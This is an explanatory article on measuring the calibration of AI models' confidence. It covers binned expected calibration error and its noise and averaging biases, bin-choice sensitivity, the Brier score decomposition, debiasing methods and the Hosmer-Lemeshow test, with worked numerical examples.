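# How Reliable Are Calibration Metrics for Certifying the Confidence of Frontier AI Models?

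## What it means for a model's confidence to be calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. If a weather service announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, its forecasts are calibrated at 70%. An AI model's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives that the answer is correct. The model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p it uses, a share p of the answers given with that confidence is correct.

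Meteorologists and statisticians have studied calibration since about 1950, but machine learning researchers took it up later. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) attributes the surge of interest in machine learning to Guo and colleagues' 2017 finding that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated. Calibration figures now appear in public claims about frontier models, the most capable models of their time. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that two OpenAI models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of hard questions from many disciplines.

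### The definition and the error

Write X for a question, f(X) for the confidence the model attaches to its answer, and Y for the outcome: 1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is not. The model is calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

The left side is the average of Y, or the share of correct answers, over all questions on which the model reports a given confidence.

The same scheme works for a classifier that spreads its probability over several options. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) define f(X) as the probability of the top option and Y as whether that option was right. This doesn't check the probabilities of the other options, which can also matter. In their example, a diagnosis system gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer, and the patient has good reason to care whether the 10% is accurate.

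Suppose a model will only ever face a hundred questions, and answers them like this:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

At 90% the model is overconfident. The true calibration error summarizes the gaps in one number and has two common forms. The L1 form averages the absolute gap, E[|E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)|]. In the table, half the answers have a gap of 0.20 and half have none, so the L1 error is 0.10. The squared form, E[(E[Y | f(X)] − f(X))²], gives 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.02. Kumar and colleagues take the square root, here about 0.14, while *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) leaves it squared. A model that was off by 0.10 on every answer would have the same L1 error but a lower root, 0.10 instead of 0.14, because squaring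 gives large gaps more weight. Anyone comparing two published figures therefore has to know which form each one uses.

A model can be miscalibrated even when its average confidence equals its accuracy. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 50%, and is right on 70% of each half. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, but neither confidence level matches how often those answers are right. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, a paper on medical risk models, call this match of averages "mean calibration" and rank it lowest of four levels. The definition above is their third level, "moderate" calibration. The fourth requires a correct probability for every possible combination of patient characteristics, and they regard it as utopian.

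### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model has no single f(X), so researchers obtain one in three main ways. They can compute it from token probabilities, for instance as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to each token (a word or word fragment) of its answer. They can ask the model for a number, called its stated confidence. Or they can sample many answers to the same question and use the share that agree with the most frequent one. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives formulas for all three, and *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 published methods into the same three categories.

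Each source yields a different f for the same model, so a calibration figure describes the combination of a model and a method for reading its confidence. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that token probabilities may be unavailable through a commercial interface, so outside testers may have fewer sources to choose from than developers. The label "self-consistency" can also refer to different methods. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), it means the average stated confidence within the majority group of answers, whereas elsewhere it usually means the share of answers in that group.

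### True error and estimate

The hundred questions in the table were the whole population, so the arithmetic gave the true error. Real populations are open-ended, such as all the questions that users will ask a medical assistant. The true calibration error depends on both the model and the population, so it can change when the population changes even if the model stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues describe a clinical example, in which an algorithm developed where a disease is common systematically overestimates risk where the disease is rarer.

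Nobody observes the true calibration error, since researchers have to estimate E[Y | f(X)] from data, as *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out. The share of correct answers in a finite set of questions depends partly on luck. The tutorial *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) uses an example of ten answers at 70% confidence, where the model counts as calibrated at that level if seven are right and miscalibrated if four are. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) has nearly the same example but calls the classifier with seven right perfectly calibrated "for the dataset". That qualification matters because a model whose true accuracy at that confidence is exactly 70% will get exactly seven of ten right only about 27% of the time, and four or fewer right about 5% of the time.

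The term "expected calibration error" (ECE) can refer to either a population quantity or an estimate of it. Chatterjee and Barber use it for the population quantity, while Berta and colleagues use it for the usual estimate, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. An ECE in a table of benchmark results is always an estimate.

### The reliability diagram

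The standard way to plot calibration is a reliability diagram, which shows the observed share of correct answers at each level of confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on or near the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The model in the table would have two points on the diagonal and one well below it, where confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.7. Many diagrams also include a histogram of the confidences to show how many answers each point represents.

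If a model uses only a few distinct confidence values, each value gets its own point on a reliability diagram. If the values vary continuously, the analyst must first group them into bins, and the diagram depends on the bins chosen. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016, using nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins, and the three diagrams differed drastically.

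Even a perfectly calibrated model's curve can be expected to depart somewhat from the diagonal by chance. To show how much, an analyst can simulate outcomes as if every confidence were correct, redraw the diagram many times, and shade the region around the diagonal where most of the curves fall. A curve that stays inside this "consistency band" is compatible with perfect calibration. But with few answers the band is wide, so the curves of many miscalibrated models would stay inside it too.

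### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. So is a model that always reports 30% and is right 30% of the time, so calibration does not measure accuracy. It also does not measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Both models have no discrimination because each reports the same confidence for every answer, so a user cannot tell from the confidence which answers are wrong.

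Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, observes that the overall frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast of it, though not an informative one. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, quantify the loss with an example. An event has a 90% chance in half of all cases and a 10% chance in the other half, and the model reports 50% every time. Its calibration error is zero, but the mean squared difference between its reports and the chances that the available information would have supported is 0.16. Recalibration cannot reduce this difference because the model reports the same number in every case.

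Good discrimination can likewise coexist with poor calibration. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models that predict ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using a validation study of two million British patients. The measure of discrimination is the AUC, the probability that a patient who develops the disease received a higher risk estimate than one who does not. The models had nearly equal AUCs: 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206.

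### Why a good Brier score does not prove calibration

A proper score is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, (f(X) − Y)², averaged over all answers. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, reporting a confidence of 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25.

Because miscalibration raises the score, it is tempting to read a low score as proof of calibration. The score also contains other things. Suppose a model uses k distinct confidence values, giving n_j of its n answers with confidence z_j. Let a_j be the share of those answers that are correct, and a the overall accuracy. Then, in the form that Dimitriadis and colleagues give,

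Brier score = (1/n) Σ n_j (a_j − z_j)² − (1/n) Σ n_j (a_j − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first sum is the squared calibration error on these answers. The sum after the minus sign measures discrimination and grows as accuracy varies more across confidence levels. For the model in the table, the formula gives 0.020 − 0.006 + 0.224 = 0.238.

A model that is right on 70 of 100 questions and always reports 70% confidence has a Brier score of 0.21, all of it from a(1 − a). A second model with the same accuracy reports 80% on each right answer and 20% on each wrong one. Its penalty is 0.04 on every answer, so it scores about five times better, even though its confidence is 20 points away from its accuracy at both levels. Because discrimination can at most cancel a(1 − a), the squared calibration error cannot exceed the Brier score. For the second model, both equal 0.04.

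The Niamey forecasts show the same mixture in real data. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the scores with a refined version of the formula:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather-centre ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Purely statistical forecast | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The purely statistical forecast beats the corrected ensemble by 0.026, and almost none of that difference comes from calibration. The raw ensemble discriminates better than the corrected one. However, it is so badly calibrated that it scores worse than a constant forecast of the average rain frequency, which would have scored 0.244.

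In question answering, a is the model's own accuracy, so it varies between models, whereas the frequency of rain is the same for every forecaster. At 70% accuracy, a(1 − a) is 0.21, and at 95% it is under 0.05. A new model can therefore get a much better Brier score than its predecessor just by answering more questions correctly.

### Testing for calibration

Testers usually use a hypothesis test to check whether chance could have produced a gap between confidence and accuracy. The test assumes a null hypothesis, which for calibration is normally that the model is perfectly calibrated. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis and the test's other assumptions, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If a model answers ten questions at 70% confidence and gets four right, a test that looks only for overconfidence gives p = 0.047. This is just below the common threshold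 of 0.05, so the tester would reject perfect calibration.

Power is the probability that the test detects a miscalibration of a given size. If the model is right 60% of the time when it reports 70% confidence, it will get four or fewer answers right out of ten about 17% of the time, so the test would miss this ten-point error in about five runs out of six.

A confidence interval is the range of true values that a statistical test on the data would not reject. "Confidence" here does not refer to the model's confidence. If a model answers seven out of ten questions correctly, a standard 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 35% to 93%. The 95% means that, if the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way over many repetitions will contain the true value.

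Seven out of ten matches 70% exactly, so no test would reject calibration on that result. But the interval also contains 50% and 90%, so the result doesn't show that the model is calibrated. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn against concluding that the null hypothesis is true because the p-value is above 0.05, since the same data would be unremarkable under many other hypotheses. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of tests and intervals were widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

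More data does not make the inference valid. Lane notes that with a big enough sample the test will inevitably reject, because real data never match a theoretical ideal perfectly. A developer with a small test set is likely to pass, and one with an enormous test set will fail over an error too small to matter. What, then, would justify calling a model calibrated?

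## Binned calibration error and its two opposite biases

The usual evidence that a model is calibrated is a low binned calibration error, listed as ECE in benchmark tables. ECE is easy to compute but biased, meaning that its average over many test sets differs from the true calibration error. Chance variation in each bin raises it, and cancellation between overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin lowers it.

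### Computing the error

The analyst sorts the answers into B bins by confidence. For each bin b, let n_b be the number of answers in it, conf(b) their mean confidence, and acc(b) the share that are correct. With n answers in total,

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

The formula does not specify the bins. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, point out that the paper that introduced ECE left this choice ambiguous. Ten answers are enough to see how much depends on it:

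| Confidence | 52% | 56% | 65% | 69% | 72% | 78% | 91% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

With bins ten percentage points wide, four bins contain answers:

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 2 | 54% | 50% | 4 | 0.8 |
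| 60–70% | 2 | 67% | 50% | 17 | 3.4 |
| 70–80% | 2 | 75% | 100% | 25 | 5.0 |
| 90–100% | 4 | 94% | 75% | 19 | 7.6 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 16.8 points. With bins twenty points wide, the same answers have an ECE of 10.0. The wider bins merge the answers between 60% and 80%, so 17 points of overconfidence and 25 points of underconfidence average out to a gap of 4 points. The ECE is 6.8 points with a single bin for all ten answers and 36.8 with a separate bin for each answer.

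### Noise bias

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and one bin holds m answers that each have confidence p and probability p of being correct. The accuracy in that bin varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). It is as likely to land above p as below, but ECE uses the absolute gap, so misses in opposite directions add up across bins. For a roughly normal quantity, the average absolute distance from the mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The expected gap in the bin is therefore √(2p(1 − p)/(πm)). If B bins share n answers equally, m is n/B, and averaging over the bins gives

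expected ECE ≈ √(2B/(πn)) × average of √(p(1 − p)).

With ten bins and p near 0.8, the formula gives these values for a model whose true calibration error is zero:

| Answers | Expected ECE |
|---|---|
| 200 | 7.1 points |
| 2,000 | 2.3 points |
| 20,000 | 0.7 points |

Halving the noise takes four times as many answers, and doubling the number of bins increases the noise by about 40%. The noise also depends on how hard the questions are. With 2,000 answers and ten bins, a calibrated model with confidence and accuracy near 50% has an expected ECE of 2.8 points, and one with both near 95% has an expected ECE of 1.2 points. So a new model can have a lower ECE than its predecessor just because it answers more questions correctly, and the same is true of the Brier score.

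More data does not remove this upward bias if the analyst uses it to add bins. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) proves that binned error has a "noise floor". If the bins narrow as the sample grows, so that the number of answers per bin stays bounded, the expected error of a perfectly calibrated model never falls below some fixed positive value. The paper weights each bin by its width instead of its share of answers, but the formula above behaves the same way. With twenty answers per bin and p near 0.8, it gives an expected error of 7.1 points at any sample size.

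Real confidences are rarely spread evenly over the bins, so Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a more realistic case. They fitted a curve to the confidences of ResNet-110, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark. They then drew artificial confidences from that curve and generated outcomes so that each confidence was exactly right, which made the true calibration error zero. They computed the binned error for a million samples of 200, using 15 equal-width bins and the RMS form, which squares the gaps. The binned error was systematically large. In a related simulation with 5,000 answers, it could still be off by two points.

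The same simulations showed that the bias is largest for perfectly calibrated models and shrinks as the true error grows. The reason is that noise around a large gap can raise or lower it, while noise around a gap of zero can only raise it. Suppose ten bins hold twenty answers each, the accuracy is 80% in every bin, and the model is overconfident by the same amount throughout:

| True error (points) | Expected ECE (points) |
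|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 20.1 |

A calibrated model and one that is five points overconfident differ by only about one point in expected ECE. The metric is therefore least informative for the models that a developer would most want to call calibrated. Subtracting a standard amount does not correct the bias, because its size depends on how the confidences are distributed. Roelofs and colleagues found that, with 200 answers, a binned error of 12% could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%.

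Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, measured the effect of sample size on a language model. They used WinoBias, a benchmark of sentences about occupations that tests for gender stereotypes, and counted a prediction as correct if the pronoun that the model preferred matched the human annotators' label. From 771 sentences they drew 100 random subsets of each size and computed the ECE of DeepSeek-8B on each subset:

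| Sentences | Mean ECE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.263 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.026 |
| 150 | 0.243 | 0.018 |
| 250 | 0.242 | 0.015 |
| 500 | 0.240 | 0.008 |

The mean falls by only 2.3 points between 50 and 500 sentences, as expected for a model whose error is about 24 points. It would fall much more for a well-calibrated model. The standard deviation at 500 sentences understates how much the estimate would vary across fresh samples, because any two subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 sentences overlap heavily. The standard correction raises it to about 0.013.

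Resampling of this kind can show how much an estimate varies, so Roelofs and colleagues concentrated on bias instead. When an analyst resamples the test set to put a confidence interval around an ECE, that ECE is usually already too high.

### Averaging bias

Noise disappears with unlimited data if the number of bins stays fixed. The binned error then settles on a value that can never be above the true error and is often below it. To see why, write D for the difference between true accuracy and confidence at a given confidence level. The true L1 error averages |D| over all answers. The binned error first averages D within each bin and only then takes the absolute value. Since the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values,

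|E[D | bin]| ≤ E[|D| | bin],

and adding up the bins gives a total no greater than the true error. Kumar and colleagues prove the same result for squared gaps and other powers. They also show that splitting bins into smaller ones can only bring the binned error closer to the true one, provided there is no noise.

For absolute gaps, the two sides are equal when D has the same sign throughout the bin. Averaging therefore doesn't lower the measured error of a model that is overconfident at every level, and even a single bin would give the right answer with enough data. Averaging lowers the measured error only in bins that mix overconfidence and underconfidence. With squared gaps, it also does so when D keeps its sign but varies in size.

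Kumar and colleagues show that, for any choice of bins, a model can have a binned error of exactly zero and a true calibration error of at least 0.49. In their construction, all confidences lie in a narrow band around 50%. Within each bin, the lower-confidence answers are all correct and the higher-confidence answers are all wrong, with the dividing point set so that the bin's accuracy equals its mean confidence. The errors therefore cancel within each bin, even though at each confidence level the model is either always right or always wrong while reporting about 50%. No amount of data would reveal the true error if the analyst kept the same bins.

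Hardly any real model would behave like this, but milder cancellation is plausible. Kumar and colleagues tested an image classifier on 25,000 images from ImageNet, a large benchmark, after adjusging its confidences with a standard recalibration method. The measured RMS calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and rose when they used more bins. They concluded that the real error was at least twice as large as the 15-bin value.

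Such an increase can come from hidden miscalibration or from noise, which also grows with the number of bins. In the RMS form, the noise of a calibrated model is about √(B × p(1 − p)/n). For p near 0.8 and 25,000 answers, that is 0.010 with 15 bins and 0.025 with 100. A rising error is therefore evidence of hidden miscalibration only after the analyst removes the noise.

Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives an example using forecasts of continuous quantities, which are calibrated when outcomes fall evenly across the forecast's percentiles. In the example, the density of outcomes swings above and below the even level fifty times across the percentile range, and the true error is about 0.127. With 10, 25 or 50 equal bins, each bin contains a whole number of swings, so the binned error is zero.

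### Choosing the number of bins

Fewer bins mean less noise but more cancellation. Take two models that each give 100 answers with 82% confidence and 100 with 88%. One is perfectly calibrated. The other is right 90% of the time at the lower confidence and 80% of the time at the higher one, so it is eight points off at both levels. Their expected ECEs are roughly:

| Bins | Calibrated model (true error 0) | Miscalibrated model (true error 8) |
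|---|---|---|
| 1, with all 200 answers | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2, one for each confidence level | 3 points | 8 points |
| 20, with ten answers each | 9 points | 11 points |

With one bin, the two models look identical. The calibrated model's measured calibration error with twenty bins is higher than the miscalibrated model's with two. The best number of bins is one for the calibrated model, because it has no miscalibration that could cancel out within a bin, and two for the miscalibrated model. An analyst would need to know which model was calibrated before choosing the number of bins.

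A common way to choose the number of bins, B, is to balance the worst-case sizes of the two biases. If the gap between accuracy and confidence changes only gradually with confidence, the averaging bias is at most proportional to the bin width, 1/B. The noise bias is proportional to √(B/n), where n is the number of samples. The two are of equal order when B grows as the cube root of n. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) proved upper bounds on the bias in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* and derived an optimal number of bins from them. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the cube-root rate for language models and notes that the measured ECE can vary significantly between 10 and 14 bins.

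Researchers do not agree on how to choose the number of bins. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) rounds down the cube root of the number of answers, which gives 10 bins for 1,000 answers and 27 for 20,000. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses Sturges' rule, which is based on the logarithm of the number of answers and gives 11 and 16 bins respectively.

Neither rule makes the two biases cancel. Balancing upper bounds limits the worst-case bias, but the actual biases depend on the model's true calibration curve, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size for a miscalibrated model, but was four or fewer for a perfectly calibrated one in their simulations. If the biases cancel on some test set, the analyst can't tell from the result, and a different sample size or model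 would change the balance. Kipnis derives the largest number of bins that preserves a test's power, but the test is for detecting miscalibration, not measuring its size.

### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

The analyst also has to decide where to put the bin boundaries. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Equal-mass bins divide the answers, sorted by confidence, into groups of equal size, so the width of the bins can vary.

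Modern classifiers report high confidence most of the time, so equal-width bins tend to put most answers into the top one or two bins and leave the others nearly empty. This makes the top bins prone to cancellation and the sparse bins prone to noise. Roelofs and colleagues compared equal-width and equal-mass bins on simulated data that resembled ten combinations of neural network and image benchmark. Equal-mass bins had lower bias for every binned estimator they tried, and the advantage was greatest on the benchmarks where confidence was most skewed.

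Equal-mass bins also make comparisons more stable. Nixon and colleagues ranked recalibration methods by their calibration error, using between 10 and 50 bins, and checked how well the rankings agreed. On a scale where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones, the average agreement was 0.59 for metrics with equal-mass bins and 0.37 for metrics with equal-width bins. Even with equal-mass bins, changing the number of bins often changed the order.

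Where answers are scarce, an equal-mass bin may have to cover a wide range of confidence to contain its share of them, which makes overconfidence and underconfidence more likely to cancel inside it.

The choice of bins also affects ECE for current language models. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark. Its ECE was 0.051 with ten equal-mass bins and 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, rising to 0.095 with 15 equal-width bins and 0.102 with 20. The answers and confidences were the same throughout, so binning alone doubled the ECE between the lowest and highest figures. Across three benchmarks, the three most common confidence values accounted for 85% of the model's responses, so moving one boundary can shift a large block of answers into a different bin.

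With so few distinct values, an analyst could give each value its own bin. That would remove averaging bias but leave the noise, which would be worst for rarely used values.

### The monotone sweep

Roelofs and colleagues propose using the data to choose the number of bins. Their method, ECE-sweep, starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time. It stops when a bin has lower accuracy than the bin just below it in confidence, and uses the last number of bins before that happened. The idea is that a reasonable model should not become less accurate as its confidence rises, so a dip is probably noise.

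Splitting the ten answers above into two bins gives accuracies of 60% and 80%, and into three gives 67%, 67% and 75%. With four bins, accuracy falls from 100% in the third bin to 67% in the fourth. The sweep therefore selects three bins, which give an ECE of 12.2 points.

To test whether this matters in practice, Roelofs and colleagues used each metric to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the one indicated by calibration curves fitted to the data. ECE with 15 equal-width bins led to the correct choice for three classifiers, and the sweep led to it for seven.

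The sweep reduces noise but does not remove it. The result is still a sum of absolute or squared gaps, so it cannot be negative, and chance still raises it when the true error is zero. The sweep also picks too many bins for perfectly calibrated models. It assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. If a model really is less accurate at 95% confidence than at 85%, the sweep will tend to treat the dip as noise and stop at wide bins, which can hide it.

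### Subtracting the noise

Another correction estimates the noise and subtracts it. This is simplest with squared gaps. In each bin, the expected squared gap equals the square of the real gap plus the variance of the bin's accuracy. The data provide an unbiased estimate of that variance, acc(b)(1 − acc(b))/(n_b − 1), as long as the bin contains at least two answers. Kumar and colleagues adopted the resulting estimator from meteorology:

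debiased squared error = Σ (n_b / n) [(acc(b) − conf(b))² − acc(b)(1 − acc(b))/(n_b − 1)].

They proved that the debiased estimator needs far fewer answers to estimate the squared error to within half its value. The number required grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins, B, for the ordinary estimator, but in proportion to √B for the debiased one. With 100 bins, these two scaling terms differ by a factor of ten.

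For the ten answers in their four original bins, the ordinary squared error is 0.033, and the debiased value is −0.092. A true squared error cannot be negative, but an unbiased estimate must sometimes fall below zero when the true value is at or near zero. Here the estimated noise exceeds the observed gaps, so the ten answers provide no evidence of either miscalibration or calibration.

The correction does not reduce averaging bias. It only corrects for noise in the estimate of the binned error, and the binned error itself may be far below the true error. In the extreme case that Kumar and colleagues constructed, the debiased estimate would average zero. Taking the square root to get an RMS figure also makes the unbiased estimate biased again. A negative estimate has no real square root, and replacing it with zero brings back some of the upward bias.

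The ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, has no equally simple correction. Kumar and colleagues suggest simulating new accuracies around the observed ones, measuring how much the extra noise raises the ECE, and subtracting the increase. In their experiments on image classifiers, this was more accurate than the uncorrected estimate, but they call it a heuristic and prove no guarantee. For a calibrated model, it is likely to subtract too little, because the simulation starts from observed gaps that chance has already enlarged, and noise adds less to a large gap than to a gap of zero.

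Roelofs and colleagues found that the sweep was less biased than the debiased estimator on realistic, miscalibrated models but more biased on perfectly calibrated ones. They conclude that the choice between them depends on what the analyst already believes about the model.

### How bins can change a ranking

The choice of bins can reverse the ranking of two models. The miscalibrated model described earlier is eight points underconfident at 82% and eight points overconfident at 88%, so its true error is eight points. A rival that reports 85% for every answer and is right 81% of the time has a true error of four points, so it is better calibrated. With plenty of data and one bin from 80% to 90%, however, the first model has an ECE of zero and the rival has an ECE of four points. Splitting that bin at 85% raises the first model's ECE to eight points and leaves the rival's at four.

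Noise can also reverse rankings. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared saved versions of a small image classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 10,000 test images. They computed the usual binned error with 5 bins and again with 2,000, which leaves an average of five images per bin. The relationship between calibration error and prediction quality reversed between the two bin counts.

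They trace this instability to an incentive in the metric. Suppose the true probabilities of 1,000 events are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster who reports each probability exactly fills all ten bins, and the formula for noise gives an expected ECE of about three points. A forecaster who always reports 50% fills only one bin and has an expected ECE of about one point. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is expected to score better even though their reports carry no information about which events will happen.

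In September 2026, Chatterjee and Barber described binned estimates as inherently biased and highly sensitive to how analysts implement them. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues warn that analysts can "fudge results", deliberately or not, through their choice of bins, and consider this especially troublesome when regulators want a universal standard for compliance.

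## The Hosmer-Lemeshow test and why biostatisticians stopped relying on it

Medical statisticians encountered the problems with binning long before machine learning researchers did. In 1980, David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow proposed a test of whether a model's predicted risks match how often an event, such as death in hospital, happens. The test groups patients by predicted risk, much as ECE groups answers by confidence, but it produces a p-value instead of an average gap. It became the usual check on medical risk models, and Hosmer and Lemeshow were among those who later documented its weaknesses.

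### How the test works

The analyst sorts the patients by predicted risk and divides them into G groups of roughly equal size, usually ten. For each group b, let n_b be the number of patients, O_b the number who had the event, and p_b their mean predicted risk, so that the model predicts n_b p_b events. The statistic, as given in SAS's *The Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test*, part of the manual for a statistics package, is

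H = Σ (O_b − n_b p_b)² / (n_b p_b (1 − p_b)).

The denominator is the variance that O_b would have if everyone in the group had risk p_b. On new data, each group therefore adds about one to H on average if the model is calibrated. H then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with G degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of G squared standard normal variables. With ten groups, a calibrated model's H exceeds 18.3 only 5% of the time, so an analyst rejects calibration if H is larger than that.

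The gaps are smaller when the analyst tests a model on the data used to fit it, because fitting pulls the predictions towards the outcomes. The test was designed for logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient characteristics and converts the total into a probability. A logistic regression with a constant term predicts exactly as many events in total as its fitting data contain. Hosmer and Lemeshow found by simulation that G − 2 degrees of freedom describe H well when a logistic regression is tested on its fitting data, which lowers the threshold for ten groups to 15.5. *A Safe Hosmer-Lemeshow Test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule as G degrees of freedom for data not used in fitting and G − 2 otherwise.

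SAS uses G − 2 degrees of freedom unless the user changes it. On new data with ten groups, that default would reject a perfectly calibrated model about 11% of the time instead of 5%, so tests of a language model on fresh questions should use G. *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters*, a study from June 2026, used cross-validation, in which each patient's risk comes from a model fitted without that patient, but its reported H = 3.20 and p = 0.921 match eight degrees of freedom. With ten, p would be 0.976.

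Lemeshow (2018), in *Assessing Calibration of Logistic Regression Models*, gives an example with 200 intensive-care patients, 40 of whom died:

| Group | Patients | Deaths predicted | Deaths observed | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 23 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 17 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 21 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 19 | 2.6 | 2 | 0.16 |
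| 7 | 20 | 3.9 | 5 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 20 | 5.5 | 4 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 20 | 7.6 | 8 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 20 | 16.1 | 17 | 0.26 |

The contributions add up to about 4.0. The test has eight degrees of freedom because the model was fitted to these same patients. This gives a p-value of 0.857, so the model passes.

### The same gaps as ECE

Dividing O_b by n_b gives the observed frequency in the group, which is acc(b) in the notation used for ECE, and p_b is conf(b). The statistic can then be rewritten as

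H = n × Σ (n_b / n) (acc(b) − conf(b))² / (conf(b)(1 − conf(b))).

H uses the same gaps as ECE, but squares them, divides them by the variance of a single outcome, and multiplies the total by the sample size. The ECE for the 200 patients is 3.6 points. A calibrated model with these predicted risks would have an ECE of about five points on 200 new patients by chance alone, so neither H nor the ECE is evidence of miscalibration here.

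One clear advantage of the test over ECE is that the chi-squared distribution can be used to work out how large H tends to get by chance. ECE comes with no indication of how much of it is noise.

Dividing by the variance gives more weight to errors in predictions near 0% or 100%. A gap of two points adds about 13 times as much to H when the predicted risk is 2% or 98% as when it is 50%. This is reasonable in a test, because a two-point gap is harder to attribute to chance where outcomes vary less. But it also makes H sensitive to single events in groups where the model expects almost none. If one of the 20 patients in the lowest-risk group had died and the predictions had stayed the same, H would have tripled to about 12 and p would have fallen to 0.15. *A cautionary note about assessing the fit of logistic regression models* (Pigeon and Heyse, 1999) warned about groups with low expected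 counts. A language model that gives many answers with 99% confidence creates the same problem, because a group of those answers should contain hardly any wrong ones.

### How sample size decides the verdict

Because H multiplies the squared gaps by n, the same miscalibration can pass or fail depending on how many patients the analyst has. *Partition for the Hosmer and Lemeshow test*, a table in the *Journal of Intensive Care*, gives predicted and observed deaths for 4,317 patients in ten groups. The ECE is 1.2 points and H is about 9.3. If the predicted risks and death rates in every group stayed exactly the same while the number of patients changed, the results would be:

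| Patients | ECE | H | p (8 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,159 | 1.2 points | 4.6 | 0.80 |
| 4,317 | 1.2 points | 9.3 | 0.32 |
| 8,634 | 1.2 points | 18.5 | 0.02 |
| 43,170 | 1.2 points | 92.6 | below 0.001 |

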